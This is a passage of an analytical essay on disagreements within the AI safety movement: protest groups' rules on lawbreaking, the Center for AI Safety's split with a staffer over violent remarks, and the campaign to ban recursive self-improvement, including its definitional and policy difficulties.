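AI safety groups that agree on the danger can still embarrass one another, and they have dealt with this mostly by staying apart. PauseAI bars its members from breaking the law, so an employee or a legislator's aide can join one of its marches with little fear of being caught up in an arrest. The movement would lose its most committed protesters to this rule if they could not join the blockades run by Stop AI, a separate organisation. Even if the two groups agreed about the law, they would find it hard to share a platform because Stop AI demands a permanent ban on AGI.

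A rule of this kind binds only members, and many people take part in an open organisation without joining it. The suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's house had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's forum over about two years, but he may never have been a member, in which case PauseAI could not have expelled him.

The Center for AI Safety faced a similar problem with John Sherman, whom it had hired as director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, Transformer reported, because of podcast clips in which he said that people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' laboratories and burning them down. The Center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down once it learned of the danger.

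Parting with Sherman protected the Center's standing with scientists and officials without silencing him. He continued to address general audiences in strong language through his own organisations. The separation was workable, but the Center could have avoided the trouble by listening to his podcast before hiring him. The separation also can't undo what people have already heard, and a listener inclined to violence may remember the original sentence and never come across the correction.

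Informal meetings, by contrast, bring people together without asking them to agree. Dony Christie held his picnic in the hope that staff of Anthropic and OpenAI could "just meet at a park in between them and work out a deal". Marketplace named nobody from either company among the guests. When one guest called safety an engineering problem, the protester Elliot Callender replied that he disagreed "pretty strongly", and they stayed on the same blanket. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* includes a more demanding offer to talk for several hours with a researcher who is optimistic about alignment, with each trying to understand the other's reasoning rather than win. Such talks can show where a disagreement lies, but nobody at them can commit a company or a campaign to anything.

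### The demand to ban RSI

By November 2026 many campaigners had settled on recursive self-improvement as the thing to stop. It looked like promising common ground because company leaders said they feared it too. In September Amodei had written that it must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

Ban RSI's *Their IPO. Our lives* sets out the demand of the San Francisco rally's organisers. They accept that AI already helps to build AI, but want to cap that help at "today's level", so that no stronger model may work on its successor. They say this ban would stop progress from accelerating without slowing its current pace. They would prefer a full coordinated pause, and call the ban an easier first step and the least that companies should do.

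The ban targets the main cause that METR found for Anthropic's recent acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that AI's growing role in research could account for about 80% of that acceleration. Holding that role at its present level would therefore remove a large source of further acceleration.

Support for the ban is harder to measure than the signs outside Anthropic suggest. The day before the rally, Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) announced a statement whose signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. They criticised the company's pursuit of recursive self-improvement (RSI), but also wanted to "curb Anthropic's political influence", which a co-founder of a competing laboratory might want regardless of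 his views on RSI. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, was more specific, asking Anthropic to stop its drive for RSI immediately and to push for a law that would make its competitors stop too.

Anthropic's share prospectus supports part of the campaigners' case. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned investors that a model which helps to build its successor could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". It also warned that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The passages that Ban RSI quotes mention concerns, including some from within the company, about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" that would grow as AI automated more research. Anthropic also told investors it was considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in control of developing its models.

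These are significant admissions, but companies going public routinely list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In the passage about existential risk, Anthropic reports that people have raised concerns but does not say that it shares them. It concedes that using Claude to help build the next Claude could be dangerous, but not that the practice should stop, and the same prospectus describes Claude's role as one of the company's most important advantages.

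The first disagreement is over what recursive self-improvement (RSI) means. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic defines it as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously", and says "we are not there yet". Anthropic could therefore support a ban under that definition and change nothing for now. The organisers' definition covers any AI that does the work of building a more powerful one, so a ban on those terms would require Anthropic to keep its next model out of its research department. "Ban RSI" could become the slogan of a conflationary alliance, in which company heads and hunger strikers both support a ban but mean different things by it.

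A second difficulty is that a strict ban at today's level would also keep stronger models out of safety research. Alexander and Mowshowitz, who disagree about much else, both imagine that success would involve AI systems doing most of the work on alignment. An exemption for safety research would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to decide what qualifies. Anthropic's 14-day wait already has such an exemption, and the company itself decides what falls under it. The ban would also have to cover customers, because if Anthropic sold a stronger model to the public, a rival laboratory could buy access and use it to develop AI.

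Supporters also disagree about who should stop and when. Raemon described the rally's main demand as a government ban "and/or" a voluntary halt by the companies. This wording lets people who think Anthropic should stop alone back the same demand as people who would support only a rule for everyone. The organisers lean towards going first, and write that all of humanity loses if each party waits for the others. The usual reply, as Tom's Hardware reports, is that some other company or country would carry on. Callender responds by proposing a treaty with China. Raemon thinks some Anthropic employees agree that everyone will have to stop but believe it is too early to stake everything on saying so. He thinks they are wrong, though he grants that this isn't entirely obvious.

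### What a division of labour can settle

Groups can leave a disagreement unresolved if each can act on its own view without undoing the other's work. Most disputes about audience and motive are like this. For example, a pastor who thinks superintelligence is immoral and a scientist who thinks it is premature can lobby for the same prohibition. The same is true of much of the choice between Plan 1 and Plan 2, because donors can fund both and some research helps both, such as research into ways to check what a company is training. Disagreements about lawbreaking are harder to leave unresolved, but groups can do so if they are separate organisations that outsiders can tell apart. Separation isn't enough when the disagreement is about violence, because an attack endangers people and damages every group.

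The dispute over whether a careful company should keep training stronger models is different, because the company can't both continue and stop. If one group tries to persuade Anthropic's managers that the world needs the company in the lead, and another tries to persuade them to stop before its competitors do, at most one can succeed. Advocates on both sides can still work together on evaluators or whistleblower protection, but they shouldn't tell the company or the public that they agree about continued training.

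Writing a law also forces a choice. A statement can leave RSI undefined and let supporters read it as they like, but a bill needs one definition, one rule about safety research and one effective date. Tegmark expected experts to work out such details after the public had demanded a ban. By then the companies' lawyers would also be working on the wording, with far more time and money to spend on it. Campaigners who settled the definition among themselves beforehand would lose some signatures, but they would know which version of the bill to oppose.
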